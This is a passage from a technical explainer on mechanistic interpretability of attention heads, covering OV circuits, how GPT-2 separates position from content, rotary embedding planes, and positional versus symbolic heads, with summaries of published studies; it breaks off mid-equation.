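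Each OV matrix in this model has rank at most 128, but the sum of 80 of them has full rank, so in principle it discards nothing. Keeping only the 256 largest of its 4,096 singular values did not reduce accuracy, so the useful information seems to occupy a small part of the space. The sum mixes heads from different layers and doesn't correspond to any step the model performs. Still, it shows that one can study what these heads extract by comparing their outputs with each other, without translating them into vocabulary tokens.

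### Where readings in vocabulary space fail

The expanded OV circuit describes what a head does to the predictions only if the source vector resembles a token embedding and the head's output goes straight to the logits. Two heads acting in sequence can violate these conditions. Let tokens A and B have embeddings $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and let the unembedding read A's logit from the first coordinate and B's from the second. An early head copies the first coordinate into the third, and a later head copies the third into the second.

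The early head's expanded circuit is zero because the unembedding ignores the third coordinate. The later head's is zero because no embedding has anything there. But when both heads attend fully to their sources, they turn A into B:

$$
W_U\, W_{OV}^{\text{late}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{early}}\, W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Ferrando and colleagues list such two-head paths, known as virtual attention heads, as separate terms in the logits. In a deep model, MLPs also come between the heads, and no single matrix describes the MLPs' effect.

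Real heads have the same problem. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines a first-layer head that helps a model count the characters it has written on a line. The head's source vectors are close to token embeddings, but its output adjusts the character count depending on whether a token is longer or shorter than average. The paper shows this by projecting the output onto directions that represent character counts. The tokens with the highest logits probably wouldn't reveal it.

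MAPS also finds least in early layers. For each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o a list of the tokens the head transforms most strongly and the tokens they map to. GPT-4o found a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but for only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers may compute general-purpose features that aren't expressed in the output vocabulary.

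The higher figures for middle layers need careful interpretation, because by then a residual vector may contain much more than its own token. Concept induction heads are concentrated in early-to-middle layers and attend to the ends of words. In "windowpane", they attend to the fragment "ane", whose embedding contains nothing about windows. A column of the expanded circuit shows what the head would do with the embedding of "ane" alone, an input it may never receive.

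Elhelo and Geva also tested source words made of several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, scores computed from single-token words still predicted head outputs about as well as they did for single-token sources, or better. The vector at the end of a multi-token country name probably contains much of the same information as the embedding of a single-token one. The test covered only relations that a vocabulary can express, so it can't show how many other operations the method misses.

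One can avoid the assumption about source vectors by running the model. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that find an answer in a long text when the question and the relevant passage share few words. For an answer token $y$ with unembedding vector $u_y$, they computed the contribution of each source as

$$
A_{ij}\, u_y^T W_{OV}\, x_j,
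$$

using the real residual vectors, and compared sources inside the relevant passage with those outside it. Such a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the person the passage connects with it.

Gema and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their queries with averages, which disrupts where the heads look but leaves their OV matrices intact. In Qwen3-8B, they ranked heads with a score that includes the OV output, and disabling the top 50 reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0. Disabling 50 heads selected by whether they attend to the token the model outputs reduced it only to 0.292. A version of the score that made the same comparison between passages but used only attention weights reduced it to 0.148, and this version beat the full score in Gemma-3-27B. Including the OV output made the selection more reliable across models, but not better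 in every one.

This score still counts only the head's direct effect on the logits, which could favour late layers. Gema and colleagues checked this with activation patching, which copies a head's activations from one run into another and so includes effects that pass through later layers. Patching also placed the most important heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but the two methods' top ten heads had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

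## Separating position from content when position vectors are added

The expanded circuits leave out position, so they can't be used to explain a head that attends to the previous token whatever that token is. GPT-2 adds position vectors to its token embeddings, so the input to a first-layer head is the sum of two known vectors. The head's attention score therefore splits into parts that depend on tokens alone, on positions alone, and on both.

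### The four terms

Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th token and $p_i$ for its position vector, so that $x_i = e_i + p_i$. Leaving aside biases, layer normalization and the constant divisor, the score is

$$
x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j.
$$

In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) started from this expansion to design a new architecture. Each term in the expansion can encode a different kind of attention preference.

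| Term (destination first) | Example |
|---|---|
| content-content | "iens" attends to "sap" |
| content-position | a full stop attends to the start of the text |
| position-content | tokens late in the text attend more to names |
| position-position | every token attends to the one before it |

For a small case, let the first two coordinates of the residual stream hold the token and the last two its position. The text is "cat dog cat", with "cat" as $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and "dog" as $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. The last two coordinates of the position vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, each a quarter turn from the one before. One head has a $W_{QK}$ that multiplies the token coordinates by 4 and ignores position. The other ignores the token and applies

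$$
4 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

to the source's position. The third token is the destination.

| Source | Content head: score | Weight | Position head: score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first "cat" | 4 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.018 |
| "dog" | 0 | 0.009 | 4 | 0.965 |
| second "cat" (itself) | 4 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.018 |

The first head attends to copies of the current token and the second to the previous token. If a single head used the sum of the two matrices, all three sources would score 4 and get equal weight. An even attention pattern can therefore result from two strong terms that balance each other.

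### Looking back a fixed distance

The position head works because its matrix turns each position vector into the next one. Suppose the position vectors lie on a circle, with $p_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, and let $R_m$ be the rotation through the angle $\omega m$. Then $R_m p_j = p_{j+m}$, and

$$
p_i^T R_m\, p_j = \cos\big(\omega (i - j - m)\big).
$$

This score depends only on the distance $i - j$ and is highest when the source is $m$ tokens back. A head with $m = 1$ attends to the previous token.

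One circle is not enough for long texts. With quarter turns, the positions repeat every four tokens, so the source five tokens back scores as high as the previous one. With one full turn per 1,000 tokens, they hardly repeat, but a source next to the peak scores 0.99998 times as much as the peak. Several circles that turn at different rates solve both problems, because their cosines all peak at distance $m$ and rarely all peak together elsewhere. Each circle uses two of a head's dimensions, so a 64-dimensional head can combine up to 32. Vaswani and colleagues built their position vectors from sines and cosines at many rates, partly because shifting a position by a fixed amount is then a linear map on its vector.

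GPT-2 learns its position vectors, but they end up with a similar shape. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions hold about 90% of their variance in GPT-2 small, and that the vectors trace a helix in those dimensions. Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models and found a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL. A reader of the post suggested that this shape lets heads use rotation to look back a fixed number of tokens. The helix also drifts along its axis, which gives heads a simpler way to favour recent tokens. A query that puts a fixed positive weight on the axis coordinate favours later sources, and the causal mask removes everything after the destination.

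A head trained on a narrow enough task doesn't need the rotation. In a toy model from *Sparse attention 4*, the destination is always the last of four tokens. Training moved the position vector of the previous token to one side of a line and those of the other three positions to the opposite side. The learned $W_{QK}$ scores pairs on the same side negatively and pairs on opposite sides positively, so the last token attends most to the one before it. This wouldn't work for a head that has to find the previous token from every position.

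*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines two first-layer heads in a two-layer attention-only model by running the model on random tokens with only the position vectors, only the token embeddings, and both. The previous-token head put all its attention on the previous token when given only positions, and all of it on the start-of-text marker when given only token embeddings. With both, it divided most of its attention between the two, and the neighbours of the previous token got about 0.07 each. The look-back-two head, with positions alone, gave 0.59 of its attention to the token two back and 0.28 to the previous one. Adding the token embeddings spread its attention over roughly the last five tokens.

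Token embeddings probably flatten the positional peak in attention, because they lengthen the residual vector and layer normalization then divides the position part by a larger number. Running a model on positions alone therefore shows which distance a head attends to most but exaggerates how much it attends there.

### Why the split is not unique

Adding the same vector $c$ to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves every $x_i$ and every score unchanged, but it changes the four terms that make up each score. For example, in one dimension with $W_{QK} = 1$, suppose both tokens have $e = 2$ and $p = 1$. Their score of 9 splits into 4 from content-content, 2 from each of the two cross terms, and 1 from position-position. With $c = 1$, $e$ becomes 3 and $p$ becomes 0, so the content-content term is 9 and the other three are 0.

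GPT-2's use of the same weights for embedding and unembedding does not settle the choice either. Adding $c$ to every token's vector changes all the logits at a position by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

The usual repair is to centre both sets of vectors. Let $\mu$ be the average token embedding plus the average position vector, and let $\tilde e_i$ and $\tilde p_i$ be what remains after subtracting each average. Then $x_i = \mu + \tilde e_i + \tilde p_i$, and none of the three parts depends on $c$. The score now has nine terms. The softmax cancels three of them, $\mu^T W_{QK}\, \mu$, $\tilde e_i^T W_{QK}\, \mu$ and $\tilde p_i^T W_{QK}\, \mu$, because they do not involve the source. That leaves

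$$
\mu^T W_{QK} (\tilde e_j + \tilde p_j) + (\tilde e_i + \tilde p_i)^T W_{QK} (\tilde e_j + \tilde p_j).
$$

The first product contains two terms, one favouring certain source tokens and the other favouring certain source positions, regardless of the destination. A query bias contributes to both terms. The second product contains centred versions of the original four terms.

Centring requires choosing whether to weight vocabulary entries equally or by frequency when averaging the token embeddings. Layer normalization divides each of the nine terms by $\sigma_i \sigma_j$, so the cancellation is exact only when $\sigma_j$ is the same for every source.

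### How GPT-2 rejoins split words

GPT-2's tokenizer splits many words, such as "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied how first-layer heads in GPT-2 small help put them back together, working almost entirely from the weights. They dropped the key bias, which has no effect, and folded in layer normalization except for its divisor. This gives six terms, four from the first fraction and two from the second:

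$$
\frac{(e_i + p_i)^T W_{QK} (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b_Q^T W_K (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j}.
$$

For a given second token, they ranked all 50,257 possible first tokens by the content-content term. In head 7, the top two for "iens" were "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". The top token for "yo" was "Tok", and for "Korea" it was "North", so the head also pairs whole words that form a name.

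They then compared these rankings with counts of adjacent tokens in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Their score, the area under the ROC curve, is 1 if every pair that occurs ranks above every pair that doesn't, and 0.5 if the ranking is random. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88. Head 1 scored 0.40 because it ranks pairs of identical tokens highest, and few words consist of one token repeated.

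The score may overstate how well some heads recognise particular token pairs. Common tokens come before nearly every other token, so a head that favoured common sources regardless of the destination would also score above 0.5. Centring the embeddings would have moved such a preference out of the content-content term, but Kamoda and colleagues did not centre them. The examples suggest that head 7, at least, recognises particular pairs.

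Rejoining a word also requires attending to nearby tokens. The source-position term from the query bias rises almost linearly along the text, while the position-position term is wavy and tends to be high near the destination. After the softmax, their sum concentrates attention on the nearest tokens, and the waves almost vanish. On real text, head 7's average pattern at position 500 was similar to this prediction, but head 1's was not. Kamoda and colleagues attribute head 1's mismatch to its strong preference for identical tokens.

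They also removed each term in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed. In both heads, the content-position and position-content terms mattered less than the other four. The source-token term from the query bias favoured rare tokens. Its rank correlation with token frequency was $-0.68$ in head 7 and $-0.31$ in head 1.

Layer normalization can also raise the first token's attention score. The first position vector has an unusually large variance, which makes $\sigma_j$ large there. Dividing a negative score by a larger $\sigma_j$ brings it closer to zero. A score of $-40$ becomes $-10$ when $\sigma_j$ is 4 instead of 1, and the first token can then outscore other tokens. In long texts, nearby tokens often score even higher, so the effect disappears.

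The analysis leaves out how the head avoids joining tokens that don't belong together. Most words are single tokens and don't need joining, but the position terms still favour the preceding token.

### Positional kernels and content weights

The terms add up in the score, but the softmax exponentiates it, so they multiply in the attention pattern. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used this to write the attention weight as

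$$
A_{ij} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{ij}\, \text{con}_{ij}}{\sum_{k \le i} \text{pos}_{ik}\, \text{con}_{ik}}.
$$

The positional kernel $\text{pos}_{ij}$ is the attention pattern the head would have if all the source tokens were identical, and the content weight $\text{con}_{ij}$ adjusts it for the token at $j$. Gibson splits the keys into content and position but does not split the queries, so the kernel combines the content-position and position-position terms and could differ for every destination token. In GPT-2 small, the kernel depends only weakly on the destination token, which is consistent with the small cross-terms that Kamoda and colleagues found.

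The formula is approximate because the divisor $\sigma_j$ depends on both the token and the position. Gibson computes the content part as if every source token were at the destination's position, and assigns the difference $p_j - p_i$ to the positional part. This split is possible because a constant $c$ can be moved between the two sets, and here $c = p_i$. The approximation works well if $e_j + p_j$ and $e_j + p_i$ have about the same length, which they do when position vectors are similar in length and nearly perpendicular to token embeddings.

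Both conditions roughly hold. In *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (2025), Gibson reports that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. Kamoda and colleagues found that the covariance between token and position vectors was on average 46 times smaller than the variance of the token embeddings.

On 100 web texts, the approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to different tokens. That figure comes from six heads with broad kernels, so it doesn't measure how well the method works for a head like head 7, which attends mainly to neighbouring tokens.

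With "the" as the destination at position 500, the kernels of the first-layer heads fell into three types:

- local kernels, which concentrate on the nearest tokens;
- slowly decaying kernels, which spread over many recent tokens;
- uniform kernels, which weight all earlier positions about equally.

Positional attention patterns tend to keep the same shape relative to the destination token as it moves through the text. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes six heads whose patterns decay exponentially over about 50 tokens.

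A broad kernel also makes the formula's denominator more stable, because the denominator then averages the content weights of many tokens. Gibson bounds its variation using the sum of the squared kernel weights, which is 1 for a head that attends to a single token and about 0.01 for an exponential decay over 50 tokens. Gibson therefore takes the denominators from one calibration text and treats them as constants, which turns the joint output of the six slowly decaying heads into a weighted sum over recent tokens.

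Gibson used this sum and the MLP's weights to select at least 100 first-layer neurons that respond to the surrounding text. One responds positively to words such as "favour" and "London" and negatively to "color" and "Texas", so it separates Commonwealth from American English. The method can find a neuron even if nothing in the calibration text activates it.

The denominators varied most in heads 0, 6 and 8, which emphasise function words to different degrees, and programming texts were outliers for heads 6 and 8. Heads 0 and 6 also score well on the test for split words, at 0.73 and 0.79. Their kernels are so broad that they are poorly suited to rejoining a word, so their scores may partly reflect a tendency to attend to common tokens. But head 8 also emphasises function words and scores only 0.44, so this tendency can't fully explain the scores.

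### Architectures that keep the terms apart

In GPT-2, any separation of position from content has to be learned in training, but several designs from the same years built it into the architecture. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) describes these designs as a second generation of position encoding, which began when Shaw and colleagues added a learned vector for the distance $j - i$ to each key. All distances beyond a limit share one vector.

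Dai and colleagues needed relative positions for a practical reason. Transformer-XL processes a long text in segments and reuses stored vectors from earlier ones. With ordinary position vectors, the fifth token of one segment and the fifth token of the next would carry the same position. They replaced the four terms with

$$
e_i^T W_Q^T W_{KE}\, e_j + e_i^T W_Q^T W_{KR}\, r_{i-j} + u^T W_{KE}\, e_j + v^T W_{KR}\, r_{i-j}.
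$$

Here $r_{i-j}$ is a fixed vector of sines and cosines for the distance, $W_{KE}$ and $W_{KR}$ are separate key matrices for content and distance, and $u$ and $v$ are learned vectors that replace the destination's position. The third and fourth terms are general preferences for certain source tokens and certain distances, respectively. Later layers use the current residual vectors in place of $e_i$ and $e_j$. Position enters only the scores, not the residual stream, so the values that a head moves contain no added position vector.

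Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted the original four terms in a trained BERT model and found that the two cross-terms looked uniform. Their design, TUPE, drops the cross-terms and gives words and positions separate query and key matrices. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, for models with the size and training data of BERT-base.

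| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| BERT with added position vectors | 82.96 |
| Separate matrices, cross-terms kept | 83.64 |
| Separate matrices, cross-terms dropped | 83.81 |
| As above, with special treatment of the marker that represents the whole text | 84.47 |

Using separate matrices accounts for 0.68 points of the improvement, and dropping the cross-terms accounts for only 0.17. The 0.17-point gain is too small to show that the cross-terms do harm, but it suggests that the model doesn't need them.

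DeBERTa, which He and colleagues introduced in the same year, kept cross-terms but made them relative. Ke and colleagues describe it as extending Shaw's scheme with a term that matches one token's position to the other's content. They see no conflict with their own results, which concern absolute positions. A verb may well attend more to the token just before it, but there is little reason for it to attend more to the 37th token of a text.

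### Why the split blurs in later layers

After the first attention layer, the residual vector also contains the outputs of heads and MLPs that have read both $e_i$ and $p_i$. An MLP is not linear, so its output for $e_i + p_i$ is not the sum of its outputs for $e_i$ and $p_i$ separately. For example, a neuron that outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise outputs 0 for $1 + (-1)$, but it outputs 1 and 0 for 1 and $-1$ separately, which add up to 1.

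Attention can also create positional information from tokens. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy found that vectors at nearby positions can be more similar than vectors at distant ones, even in models with no position vectors, both trained and randomly initialized. For example, if a head attends equally to every token so far, its output at position $i$ is an average over the first $i$ tokens, so neighbouring positions average nearly the same tokens. If the tokens' values are perpendicular and equally long, the outputs at positions $i < j$ have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{i/j}$, which is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 and 0.5 for positions 100 and 400. A later head could find nearby tokens by comparing these averages. Tracing everything back to $e$ and $p$ would classify this positional information as content,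 because it comes from the tokens.

One can instead average the residual vectors at each position over many texts, then treat the average as the position part and the remainder as the content part. This defines both parts in any layer, but the remainder may still depend on position. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for nouns and $-1$ for verbs early in a text, and the reverse later on. If nouns and verbs are equally common at each position, the average is 0 everywhere and the whole coordinate counts as content, yet a head can use it to distinguish nouns from verbs only in combination with information about position.

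## Separating position from content under rotary embeddings

GPT-2 adds position vectors to its token embeddings, so each head compares both content and position through a single $W_{QK}$. Most current language models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Jianlin Su developed this method in a series of blog posts, according to EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás et al., 2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use it. With rotary embeddings, a head still has one $W_{OV}$, but its query-key matrix is different for each distance between the two tokens being compared.

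### A matrix for every distance

Only the difference between the two tokens' rotations affects their score. If $t = i - j$ is the offset, meaning how many tokens back the source is, the score is

$$
s_{ij} \propto x_i^T\, W_{QK}(t)\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK}(t) = W_Q^T R_{-t} W_K.
$$

van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues (2025), in *A Circular Argument*, showed that rotary embeddings are one of the most general ways to encode relative position in one-dimensional data such as text.

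Take a head with $d_{head} = 2$ whose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity, and let the rotation be a quarter turn per token. Then

$$
W_{QK}(0) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
W_{QK}(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
W_{QK}(2) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

A source identical to the destination has a positive score at offset 0, zero at offset 1 and a negative score at offset 2. Eigenvalue positivity goes from 1 to 0 to $-1$. Most studies of weights examine the product $W_Q^T W_K$, which is the matrix for offset 0 only, where a token attends to itself. The symmetry score of 0.00 for LLaMA3-8B, for example, doesn't measure the symmetry of the matrices at other offsets.

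The rank limit still holds at every offset. Because the rotation is invertible, a head whose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have full rank reads the destination and the source through the same two subspaces at every offset. The offset changes only how the head pairs directions in one subspace with directions in the other.

### The score as a sum over planes

Each pair of coordinates that the model rotates together spans a plane, and plane $c$ turns by $\theta_c$ radians per token. In the standard scheme,

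$$
\theta_c = 10{,}000^{-2(c-1)/d_{head}}, \qquad c = 1, \dots, d_{head}/2,
$$

so the speeds fall from 1 radian per token to about 1/10,000.

Let $q_c$ and $k_c$ be the parts of the query and key in plane $c$ before rotation. Their dot product after rotation is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If $\varphi_c$ is the angle of $q_c$ minus the angle of $k_c$, then rotating the key back by $\theta_c t$ widens the difference to $\theta_c t + \varphi_c$. Adding up the planes gives

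$$
s_{ij} \propto \sum_c |q_c|\, |k_c| \cos(\theta_c t + \varphi_c).
$$

The table shows the cosine for a fast plane ($\theta = 1$) and a slow one ($\theta = 0.0001$), each with two values of $\varphi$.

| Plane | Offset 1 | Offset 10 | Offset 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, $\varphi = 0$ | 0.540 | $-0.839$ | 0.562 |
| Fast, $\varphi = -1$ | 1.000 | $-0.911$ | 1.000 |
| Slow, $\varphi = 0$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
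| Slow, $\varphi = 2$ | $-0.416$ | $-0.417$ | $-0.505$ |

The fast plane with $\varphi = -1$ gives its highest score to the previous token, but it scores a source 1,000 tokens back almost as high, because 999 radians is almost exactly 159 full turns. As with position vectors on circles, a head needs planes that rotate at several speeds to single out one distance. In the slow plane, the score barely changes between offsets 1 and 10 but depends strongly on $\varphi$, which is determined by the contents of the two tokens' vectors.

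Content and position don't separate completely even within one plane. The cosine peaks at $t = -\varphi/\theta$, so changing a key's angle also changes the distance at which it peaks. Turning the key by 0.5 radians moves the peak by half a token in the fast plane and by 5,000 tokens in the slow one. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call this an entanglement of "what" and "where". The four-term expansion that works for GPT-2 can't separate the two, because under rotary embeddings position multiplies content instead of being added to it.

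### Fast planes for position, slow planes for content

The original argument for rotary embeddings was partly that they make attention scores decay with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, showed that this depends on the query and key vectors. Scores decay when every entry of both vectors is 1, but when the entries are independent Gaussian numbers, the expected score is zero at every distance. They proposed that models benefit from a range of rotation speeds, using fast planes to attend to particular positions and slow planes to match content.

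Their main evidence comes from Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 planes each. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the product $|q_c|\,|k_c|$ limits how much a plane can contribute to the score. Averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations, these lengths were much greater in the slowest-rotating planes in every layer. Value vectors, which the model doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern.

Two heads in the first layer stood out for their use of fast planes. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous one. Barbero and colleagues showed how a previous-token head can work. All the keys are the same, and the query is that key turned back by one token's rotation, so it lines up with the source at offset 1 in every plane. They also proved that a head without position encoding can't attend to the previous token in every text, because if a text repeats a single token, all the keys are identical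 and all the sources tie. The proof applies most directly to the first layer, since later layers can use positional information that earlier attention has created.

Some heads use both fast and slow planes. One head in Gemma attends to an apostrophe if it is the previous token, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. It seems to use fast planes to check the previous position and a band of slow planes to find the marker.

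However, even a plane that rotates by only 1/10,000 of a radian per token completes about two turns over 128,000 tokens, so matching vectors get negative scores at some distances. Llama 3 replaces the 10,000 in the formula with 500,000, which reduces the rotation over the same span to less than a third of a radian. Barbero and colleagues instead tried leaving the slowest planes unrotated. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss; lower is better).

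| Planes left unrotated | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| Slowest quarter | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| All | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated gave the best results, as the hypothesis predicts. But the gain on FlanV2 was tiny, and on Wiki even leaving the fastest quarter unrotated was slightly better than rotating everything. More importantly, rotating only the fastest quarter closed 83% of the gap on Wiki between no rotation and full rotation, so a model can evidently get most of the benefit of rotation without rotating its slow planes.

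### Slow planes that carry position

A slow plane can also make attention depend on position. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, looked for planes with unusually large queries and keys in three models. In Phi-1, a small model from Microsoft, the largest values were concentrated around plane 12 of 16, counting from zero. This plane turns by about 0.001 radians per token, so it makes about a third of a turn over the model's 2,048-token context.

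To isolate the effect of distance, Jonasson averaged the queries and the keys of one head and rotated the averages relative to each other. Plane 12 contributed about $-35$ to the unscaled score at offset 0, and its contribution was more negative at larger offsets. Over the first 50 tokens, removing the plane raised all the scores by nearly the same amount, so the attention weights after the softmax barely changed. At longer distances, the other planes' cosines sometimes lined up again, and without plane 12 the head would have attended to distant tokens at certain intervals.

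Jonasson calls a plane like this a rotary offset feature: its average contribution is lower at every later offset, up to the context length $T$, than at offset 0. The plane must therefore turn less than once over the context, so $\theta < 2\pi/T$. Its contribution also has to fall at first, which requires $\varphi$ to lie between 0 and $\pi$. The cosine returns to its starting value when $\theta t + \varphi = 2\pi - \varphi$. For this to happen only after $T$, we need

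$$
\varphi < \pi - \frac{\theta T}{2}.
$$

Jonasson measures the angle in the opposite direction, so this becomes a lower bound. In Phi-1, most planes with large values fell within or close to these limits. Rotary offset features also appeared in Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Averaging removes most differences in content, so this method can't show how much content the slow planes carry. But one slow plane, plane 12, did distinguish some tokens in the head Jonasson examined. Only two of more than 800 keys, an end-of-text marker and the first line break, made a positive contribution in this plane. Both were attention sinks, tokens that draw a large share of attention from many destinations. Plane 12 therefore helped to suppress distant tokens and to select these two.

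The less precisely a head must locate the source, the slower its positional planes can be. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, trained a single head to decide whether a marked token lay inside a window at a fixed distance. As the window grew wider, the head used slower planes. This is expected from Fourier analysis, because broad shapes consist mainly of slow waves. The task required almost no content matching, so a head's use of slow planes does not by itself show that it is matching content.

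Heads in real models also differ in the rotation speeds they use. In Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues found one head that spread its attention over hundreds of tokens and used the planes fairly evenly, and another that attended to only one or two tokens and used a few planes heavily. They then let each head learn its own speeds and its own scaling of the scores, so each head had its own family of rotations as well as its own weights. Models with up to 2.7 billion parameters had higher average accuracy on seven benchmarks with this method than with standard rotary embeddings or partial rotation.

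The idea that long-range retrieval depends mainly on content has better support. In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the 15% of heads in Qwen3 models that were best at finding related text far away. They trained 16-dimensional projections of the queries and keys before rotation, which found the relevant tokens with over 90% recall. This shows that the heads can find distant matches without rotation. It doesn't show that slow planes alone hold the content, because the projections could draw on any plane.

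### Heads that follow positions and heads that follow tokens

Whether a head is positional can also be defined without reference to planes. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, ask what happens to a head's scores when the source vectors trade places. Let $a_{kj}$ be the score that the vector now at position $k$ would get at position $j$, for a fixed destination. The head acts positionally on that input if $a_{kj}$ depends only on $j$, and symbolically if it depends only on $k$. With two sources, a positional and a symbolic head might have the tables

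$$
\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad \text{and} \qquad
\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

In the original order, both give scores of 3 and 1, which lie on the diagonal. We can't distinguish them from one attention pattern, but we can by swapping the sources.

A head can act in both ways at once only if all its scores are equal, and Urrutia and colleagues proved an approximate version of this. Choose $j$ and $k$ independently at random and write

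$$
a_{jj} - a_{kk} = (a_{jj} - a_{kj}) + (a_{kj} - a_{kk}).
$$

The first bracket is zero for a positional head, because only the vector changes. The second is zero for a symbolic head, because only the position changes. The variance of the scores is half the average square of the left side, and $(x + y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$, so

$$
\text{Var}(a_{jj}) \le \mathbb{E}(a_{jj} - a_{kj})^2 + \mathbb{E}(a_{kj} - a_{kk})^2.
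$$

If both averages on the right are small, the scores are nearly equal and the head attends almost evenly. A head can also depend on both position and content, as the one for apostrophes does, and a head may act positionally on one text and symbolically on another.

The test on real models used prompts with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. Pairs of statements were swapped, and the average attention on the two locations was compared before and after. For example, if the averages are 0.9 and 0.1 and stay the same after the swap, the positional score (a cosine similarity) is 1 and the symbolic score is about 0.22. If the averages switch locations, the scores are reversed. Averages of 0.5 and 0.5 give 1 on both, so two high scores indicate even attention. The final scores give more weight to swaps of statements that receive very different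 amounts of attention.

In Gemma-2-2B, early heads tended to be positional and late heads symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues then treated each plane as a small head. Slow planes acted symbolically, moderately fast ones positionally, and the fastest often scored high on both. The result for the fastest planes seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding that positional heads rely on them, but the metric may explain the difference. A plane that turns by 1 radian per token completes a turn in about six tokens, roughly the length of one statement, so averaging over a statement would hide most of the plane's preference for particular positions.

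### Controlling which speeds a head can use

To test causation, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single head and a single plane, whose rotation speed they chose. In the index task, the last token gives a position and the model must output the symbol there. In the retrieval task, the last token names a symbol and the model must find the pair that contains it. Models with a slow plane failed at the index task, and models with a fast plane failed at retrieval.

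Accuracy also depended on where the answer was in the prompt. It was lowest for answers in the middle when the plane rotated too slowly for the index task, and highest there when the plane rotated too fast for retrieval.

In a third task, the symbol occurs at least twice and the model has to return the pair from its last occurrence. One plane couldn't solve this, but two could if one didn't rotate and the other rotated slowly enough to keep distant positions distinct.

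These experiments show that a head needs suitable rotation speeds, but which speeds are suitable depends on the length of the text. The proof for the index task uses a plane that turns by $\pi/n$ radians per token for a text of length $n$, because a plane that completes a full turn within the text gives several positions the same score. For 10,000 tokens, that is about 0.0003 radians per token, close to the slow end of the standard range. Together with the results on windows and offset features, this suggests a weaker version of the frequency hypothesis, in which a plane can match content if it hardly turns over the distances that matter to the head and can distinguish positions if it turns appreciably over them.

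### Designs that separate the parts

Partial rotation applies the rotation to only some coordinates of each query and key. If the subscripts $r$ and $u$ mark the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for rotated and unrotated coordinates, then

$$
W_{QK}(t) = W_{Q,r}^T R_{-t} W_{K,r} + W_{Q,u}^T W_{K,u}.
$$

The second term is an ordinary QK matrix that stays the same at every distance. Phi-1 rotates 32 of the 64 coordinates in each head and DeepSeek-V2-Lite rotates 64 of 192, while Llama-2-7B rotates all 128. The split is exact, but it doesn't fully separate position from content, because the rotated term still depends on the tokens and the unrotated one can use any positional information that earlier layers have left in the residual stream.

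Latent attention has a practical reason to separate the two. A model can save work by multiplying $W_Q^T W_{UK}$ out in advance, but a rotation between these two matrices would make the product depend on the offset. The model therefore leaves the keys from the short stored vector $c_j$ unrotated and appends a small rotary key computed directly from $x_j$:

$$
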